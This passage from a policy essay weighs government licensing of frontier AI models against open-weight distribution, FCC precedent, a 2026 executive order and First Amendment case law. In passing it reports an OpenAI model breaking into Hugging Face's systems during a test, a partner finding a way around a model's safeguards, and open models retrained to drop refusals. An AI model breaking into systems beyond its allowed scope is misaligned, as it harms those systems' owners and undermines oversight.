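In its post on DeepSeek, IGP accused OpenAI of conflating DeepSeek's model with its China-based app. A government can block the app, but it has no comparable way to block a copy of the model on someone's own computer.

Deciding who should hold the licence is also hard. People retrain open-weight models, combine them and publish the results under new names. Guha and colleagues noted that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had more than 120,000 models in 2023. If a hospital used a model that had been modified twice, by different people, and it gave dangerous advice, the original developer, both modifiers and the hospital could each blame someone else. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, list the difficulty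 of defining the regulated product among the reasons drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly.

Marcus wanted licence holders to monitor how people use their models, which the developer of an open model also cannot do. The preprint *AI Goes Off the Grid* describes open-source models on personal devices as invisible to regulators and stripped of safety constraints.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and wrote the Brookings commentary against licensing, compared unlicensed AI models to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station that consisted of only a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic. "Pirate AI" would probably be harder to find, because the FCC traces illegal stations by their signals and a model running on a private computer doesn't broadcast one.

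A licence that required recall and monitoring would therefore ban open weights in practice, even if the law never mentioned them. An agency could avoid this by testing an open-weight model once, before release, and afterwards requiring only what the developer could still do. The test would have to be stricter than for a closed model, because users can retrain an open-weight model to comply with harmful requests. Testers would have to try retraining it themselves, as well as check that it refuses such requests.

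### Regulation without a licence

Wheeler called Altman's plan "two-thirds of the right idea" because he wanted the standards and the agency but not the licence. He drew on the example of the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time, he wrote, the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and the licensees used their economic power to gain political power.

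The comparison with broadcasting is imperfect because airwaves are scarce. One station's licence can keep another off a frequency, whereas an agency could license any number of AI models. But Wheeler's account of how licensees weakened their obligations does not depend on scarcity, and it is the more worrying part of the comparison for anyone designing an AI regulator.

Wheeler illustrated his alternative with Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the toy's effects on other users of the airwaves and left its design to the manufacturer. He wanted AI rules to work the same way, with standards for results that apply to every provider. But a standard that a product must meet before sale is a condition on release. How much Wheeler's system would differ from licensing depends on whether developers could certify their own models, as manufacturers of many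 simple electronic devices can, or would have to wait for the agency's approval.

Later events in Mueller's telephone example favour regulation. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, described in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026) how AT&T fought for decades to stop customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network. The FCC's *Carterfone* decision ended this in 1968. He said the decision was seen as making way for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem, and through the modem for the internet.

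So the FCC, a central authority, opened up the network that Mueller thinks such an authority would have closed. But in the 1950s it had sided with AT&T against the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece, until a court overruled the agency. The FCC's record over the two decades therefore offers support for both Mueller's view and Ramzanali's.

Ramzanali testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 July 2026, shortly after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. He called for mandatory government testing of closed and open-weight models before deployment, and said developers should be required to reduce the risks that the tests revealed. The remedies would differ because developers have more control over closed models after release. He insisted that testing should not lead to a ban on open-weight models, which he said help competition,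 research and the response to cyberattacks. On the last point, he cited a news report that a Chinese model had stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

Ramzanali wanted the testing agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure repair their systems. This could work fairly well for cyber risks, because the repairs would protect against open and closed models alike. An open-weight model that would help a novice make a pathogen is a harder case if no repair elsewhere reduces the danger. The government would then have to stop that model or accept the risk. Stopping it would require a legal power that the developer could rightly see as similar to a licensing agency's, even if the government did not ban open-weight models as a category.

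Public funding could make any of these regulators less dependent on industry. If Congress paid for testing and funded salaries close to those at AI companies, small developers would face lower costs and the agency would need less outside help. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would also help, though more against capture in the agency's first years than against the slow erosion that Wheeler described, which only continued political attention can prevent.

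Even without licensing, the market is not fully open to competition. Ramzanali gave the example of Windsurf, a coding start-up that relied on Anthropic's models. Anthropic curtailed Windsurf's access after press reports that OpenAI would buy the start-up. Anthropic was selling its own coding tool at the time. Ramzanali suggested forbidding model providers from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. In remarks published by the French telecoms regulator, Wheeler (2026) described computing power as an "anticompetitive moat" and closed models as the final bottleneck. This concentration will not disappear if developers are left unregulated, though licensing could make it worse.

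### The gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models are the main check on that concentration. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The difference in score was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. A model can do well on a public test because its training data contained the questions, so private tests probably better indicate how open-weight models perform on unfamiliar work.

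Opponents of licensing can take these figures as evidence that the market is competitive. A customer who dislikes OpenAI's prices or rules can download a model that is only some months behind in ability, and this required no action by a regulator. Supporters can treat the same gap as a warning, because any dangerous ability in a closed model may be available for download within a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report from 29 October 2026 that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported a similar result from Mythos in April.

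These estimates all come from a market without compulsory licensing, so they don't measure the effect of a licence. If a licence delayed closed American models by three months, the gap would shrink without any open-weight model getting better. If it blocked American open-weight models instead, the overall gap might hardly change, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and a US agency could not stop DeepSeek from releasing its next model.

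## Licensing and free expression

A government that can stop a company from releasing a model may also gain influence over what people can say or learn with it. Mueller raised this worry in 2025, when he reviewed the Californian draft for the Internet Governance Project. The draft dealt with image models that readily produce synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. It suggested that suppliers of training data should check for real abuse images and that application makers should check whether their products could generate similar ones. Mueller concluded that, to some people, AI governance means "pre-emptive control of what generative AI can express". He thought such control, which would extend from training data to consumer applications, would sometimes amount to censorship.

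The example is weak support for his argument, because possessing real abuse images is a crime and searching a dataset for them suppresses no lawful speech. But a regulator could use the same method on lawful material by telling developers what to remove from their data and what their products must refuse to draw. Mueller made a similar point about the early internet, writing that if governments had controlled its development, authoritarian ones would have worked through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to keep unwanted information out of their countries.

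In a June 2026 post, the Internet Governance Project also warned against taking lightly the pre-release review of communication technology by a government's "national security apparatus". It compared such review to the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon. For decades afterwards, officials tried to keep strong encryption from civilians so that the government could continue its surveillance.

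Neither text contains a constitutional argument, and the June post was about a voluntary programme, so the legal case against licensing has to come from other writers and the courts.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump created that programme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how capable models are at cyber operations. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, decides which models qualify.

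Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days come before this limited early release, so they don't necessarily delay the public release.

The order sets a threshold and provides for an evaluation, but it does not create a licence, because developers can decline to take part and the order gives no official the power to refuse a release. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without authority from Congress, and the order cited none.

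Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government's side said a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

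The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared the model for wide release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, because the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the administration had still not published its framework by 13 October.

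IGP's encryption comparison fits the directive to Anthropic better than it fits the order. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on export-control rules, and the government had also used export licences to restrict encryption. In both cases a rule about foreigners also limited what Americans could publish or use, because it is hard to tell which users of a website or chatbot are foreign. The government's reasons for control are less alike. Encryption mainly protects its users, and officials disliked it because it obstructed surveillance. A model that finds software flaws can be used to attack other people, so the government has a better reason to examine it.

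### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

The encryption controls led to the court cases that lawyers now apply to AI. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission, and he sued in 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel held in 1996 that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech. She then ruled the licensing rules unconstitutional, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed 2–1 in May 1999.

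The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling less than five months later, in September, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case went back to Patel, who ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing to sue. *Bernstein* is still famous for establishing that code is speech, but it left no binding appellate precedent.

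*Junger v. Daley* is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same kind of export rules, and in 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which settled the point for the four states in its circuit. The judges reversed the lower court and sent the case back for reconsideration under the loosened rules, without deciding whether the government could require a licence to export source code.

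The Third Circuit took a narrower view of when code is speech in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a newer case about computer files for 3D-printed guns. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the judges said that code is not speech merely because a person wrote it, and that a plaintiff must give facts showing that the code communicates ideas and doesn't simply operate a machine. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement between the appeals courts.

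Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, look more like machinery than source code does. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that engineers do not use weights to express ideas to each other and cannot understand weights by reading them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital-rights group, took a more protective view and told the government that the First Amendment might require it to tailor its policy on open models.

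Rozenshtein allows an important exception. Nobody reads the compiled code of a video game either, yet the government could not ban the game's sale, because people have a right to play it. Blocking a model's weights might likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He thinks this seldom matters for weights, since most people use models that run on a company's servers. But a licence for frontier models would also cover those models, so the legal status of their outputs probably matters more than that of the weights.

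The best-known ruling on AI outputs came from a Florida federal court on 21 May 2025. A mother had sued Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, over her teenage son's suicide, and the company asked the court to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused. In the order, quoted by Courthouse News, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to the Free Speech Center.

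Both opponents and supporters of licensing can make too much of this ruling. It was an early decision by a single trial judge, which binds no other court, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises the judge's analysis as cursory. The case was also about compensation for past harm, so it did not test a power to stop a model's release.

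Scholars disagree on questions the ruling left unresolved. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no right to receive them. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, counters that Americans may encounter ideas whatever their source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. Salib takes a middle position and compares outputs to loudspeakers, which help people speak but receive weaker protection. Barthold's argument about listeners seems the hardest to dismiss, because a ban on asking chatbots about abortion or gun rights would restrict what citizens can learn even if chatbots have no rights.

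### Prior restraint

If releasing a model is protected expression, requiring a licence looks like a prior restraint, a government bar on expression before it takes place. US courts are particularly suspicious of such restraints. Mark and Scher (2025), who favour restricting dangerous models, distinguish two kinds in *Governing AI R&D*. A classic prior restraint forbids publication outright, and the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger to justify it. They think classifying AI research would have to meet this standard. They call a licence to release a model an administrative prior restraint and expect courts to allow it if the procedure is fair.

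The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion describes an unfair procedure. According to LexPlug's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, the encryption rules failed because officials had boundless discretion and applicants had no assurance of a prompt decision or court review. The directive to Anthropic had similar faults. The company received no public standard to meet and no date by which the government would reconsider.

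A licensing law could easily include a deadline and a right of appeal, but the burden of proof is a harder problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film unprotected. A drug-style licence would instead require the developer to prove that its model is safe. If courts treated AI models like films, they might reject that requirement, which is the part of the scheme that safety advocates value most.

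### Capability tests and ideas

Courts would probably not treat every model licence like film censorship. They apply a lighter test to rules unrelated to the message, under which the government needs an important interest and must not restrict speech more than necessary. In 2001, as Rozenshtein recounts, the Second Circuit used this test to uphold an injunction against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the code was partly speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court exempted a neutral permit system for park events from *Freedman*'s special procedures, as long as officials had clear standards and courts could review their decisions.

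The main reply to IGP is that an agency can test whether a model can break into a defended network without examining what it writes about taxes or religion. Regulators already approve products that carry speech. The FCC, for example, requires phones to pass radio emissions tests, and nobody considers that censorship of phone calls. The June order, as written, is similarly limited, since its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities.

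This reply applies less clearly to biological risk. A program that attacks a computer causes harm by running, but instructions for making a pathogen cause harm when a person reads and follows them. The government would be restricting the information because of what it tells people, which normally calls for a stricter test. The government could still win, because preventing mass deaths is about as strong an interest as it can have. It would need evidence that the model gives people substantially more help than a library does, which is close to the marginal-risk standard that Mueller endorsed.

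### What would keep the criteria narrow?

The original proposal already contained a criterion that officials could broaden. One of the two dangerous capabilities Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 was the ability to manipulate people's beliefs. Persuasion is an ordinary purpose of speech, so an agency testing for manipulation would have to decide which arguments were fair. Officials who distrusted a model's politics could call its answers manipulative without changing the law.

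Secrecy makes such a change hard to notice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the classified thresholds in the June order might let the government widen its review without telling the public. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has issued an order against "woke AI". The James Madison Institute, on the other side of American politics, makes much the same argument, citing China's veto over what AI products may say as a warning. Neither think tank offers evidence that US officials have made such a demand.

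Congress could reduce the danger by listing the capabilities that justify refusing a license and forbidding the agency to consider a model's viewpoint. But a fixed list may miss the next dangerous capability. A reasonable compromise would let the agency change the tests and numerical thresholds, while only Congress could add to the list. The agency could publish its criteria and reasons but keep the most dangerous test questions secret. A developer denied a license could then ask a court whether the refusal was actually based on a listed capability.

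Informal pressure is harder to prevent. Federal law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters, but in September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, suggested that stations could face regulatory consequences over remarks by the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC took Kimmel's programme off the air for several days. An AI company that needs approval for every major model would have similar reasons to comply without going to court, and courts can't review a threat unless someone challenges it. This is the strongest version of IGP's objection, and well-drafted criteria only partly address it.

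However, rejecting licensing would not remove the danger IGP fears, that security agencies will control communication technology. The government took Fable and Mythos offline without a licensing law, probably under export rules that Congress wrote with other technologies in mind. Addressing the danger would also mean narrowing those rules, or at least requiring public reasons and quick access to a court when officials use them against a model.
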